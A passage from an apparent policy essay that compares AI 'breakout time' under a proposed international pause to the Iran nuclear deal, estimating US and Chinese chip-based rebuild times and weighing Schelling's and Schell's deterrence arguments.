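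Under the nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, because it had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. An AI agreement that caps training runs but leaves the chips in place is more like a deal that lets Iran keep every centrifuge as long as it enriches only to reactor grade. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment again. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days.

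The comparison with nuclear breakout fails in other ways too. Physics fixes the work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, so an AI breakout time has to be recalculated even if nobody buys more chips. The parties to an AI agreement would already have trained frontier models and might hold copies, whereas Iran had never built a bomb. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment from a sample, but it is harder to tell permitted from forbidden work on a chip, and many of the tools for doing so don't exist yet.

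### A two-to-three-year target for AI

The September 2026 proposal for an AI breakout time follows the design of the Iran nuclear deal. It would limit how capable permitted models can be, so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the most capable one would need two to three years to build a dangerous model. "Dangerous" means able to improve itself without people or to help someone carry out an attack with a biological weapon.

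The paper gives two reasons for aiming for a longer breakout time than the one year used for Iran. Progress speeds up as models help build their successors, so the last fifth of the way takes less time than the fifth before it. This speedup also makes the total time hard to predict, so the paper adds a margin to the year that governments need to react.

That is sound, though the year for governments is admittedly arbitrary, but the target is hard to reach. The author thinks that at current rates AI is one to two years from full self-improvement, and that open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Deleting the closed models, which the proposal favours for at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest, would move everyone back to the open ones. On the author's figures, full self-improvement would then be 1.5 to 2.7 years away, so deletion alone meets the lower end of the target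 only if the more optimistic guess is right. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the delay.

The proposal assumes an even trade between chips and model strength, so a pause that permits a stronger model and N chips might be as safe as one that permits a weaker model and 2N chips. Halving the chips doubles the time needed for a training run of known size. But the path to a dangerous model consists largely of research, and in Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace of research. By that rule, doubling a one-year breakout time would require removing three-quarters of the chips.

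If a dangerous model needs about as much computing as a successor to Astra, the successor row of the earlier table gives a rough sense of scale. The computing would take two to three years on 600,000–900,000 reassigned H100e at 35% utilisation. China's middle estimate for late 2026 is already below that range, because its 600,000 or so reassigned chips run at 25% utilisation and do the work of about 450,000 at 35%. The American middle estimate is about 6 million, so the United States would have to cut its chips seven- to tenfold. Setting the same limit for both countries would therefore hardly affect China, which could make the limit very hard to negotiate.

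### Time to detect and respond

A rebuild time is long enough if it exceeds the time other governments need to notice, decide and act. They would easily notice an open withdrawal. In a dispute, the MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council calls for an inspection. These steps could all be completed within a week or two, but the council decides by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

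Two weeks is much shorter than the eight weeks of fixed time, but much longer than the few hours a large party needs to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors should treat clearing customers off the chips, rewiring and test runs as the warning, because by the time a run exceeds the cap, the rebuild is at a late stage and those preparations are already done.

The least studied part is how governments would respond to the warning. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Sanctions would probably take longer to work than most of these rebuilds would take. Stopping chip exports would not stop a rebuild that uses chips already installed. A kill switch would work immediately, if one existed. Without one, the most readily available response is for the other side to rebuild too.

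Whether that works depends on the gap between the parties' retraining times. With the late-2026 stocks, the United States could reassign about 6 million H100e and retrain a lost model in 9.5 weeks, while China would need 29 weeks. The United States could therefore wait more than 19 weeks after China began and still finish at the same time, but China would finish nearly 20 weeks behind the United States even if it responded the same day.

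If an agreement caps only training runs and both countries' chip stocks grow 2.5-fold a year for three years, the time needed to rebuild frontier AI falls to 8.1 weeks for the United States and 9.4 for China. The gap between them shrinks from 20 weeks to just over one, so whichever country starts two weeks earlier finishes first.

### Is a short rebuild time dangerous?

Strategists argued over the same situation with nuclear weapons. In "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on deterrence, asked what would happen after every country had given up its bombs. The knowledge of how to build them would remain, so he expected "a nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries kept plans for rapid rearmament, with drills, staff on alert and targets chosen in advance so that they could strike their rivals' facilities first. In any serious crisis, each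 would fear that another had already started rearming, and the first to finish could coerce the rest.

His argument applies most strongly to an agreement that caps training runs but lets chips accumulate. If every party needs eight or nine weeks to rebuild, a party that starts two weeks early finishes first, so each has a reason to start on a rumour. On this argument, the remedy is to lengthen everyone's rebuild through fewer chips, slower links or deleted weights.

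Jonathan Schell drew the opposite conclusion in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted countries to abolish nuclear weapons but keep the ability to make them again, and he thought this ability would itself be a deterrent. A state that broke the agreement would know that its rivals could rearm in weeks, so it would gain little and might lose a great deal. On this view, a short rebuild time discourages countries from breaking the agreement, while a very long one would reward cheating because the other countries couldn't respond in time.

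Gan's model of a pause partly follows Schell's logic. A government that discovers a breach in time restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. Between equally capable countries, the agreement holds only if a country needs a long enough lead for its breakout to be decisive. If a lead of a week or two is enough, Schell's deterrent fails, because the second country finishes its model too late to use it.

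The deeper disagreement is about what a government fears. If it fears that a rival will get ahead, a matching rebuild addresses that fear. MIRI fears the finished system itself, whoever builds it, so it sees a second rebuild as adding to the danger. Nuclear rearmament differs because a state can leave its bombs in storage.

On Schell's view, limits should keep the parties' rebuilding times close together, and the length of those times matters less, while on Schelling's view the times should be long. A low, equal chip cap would satisfy both, since two parties with 45,000 chips each would both need about a year of computing, but it would also hurt commercial AI the most.
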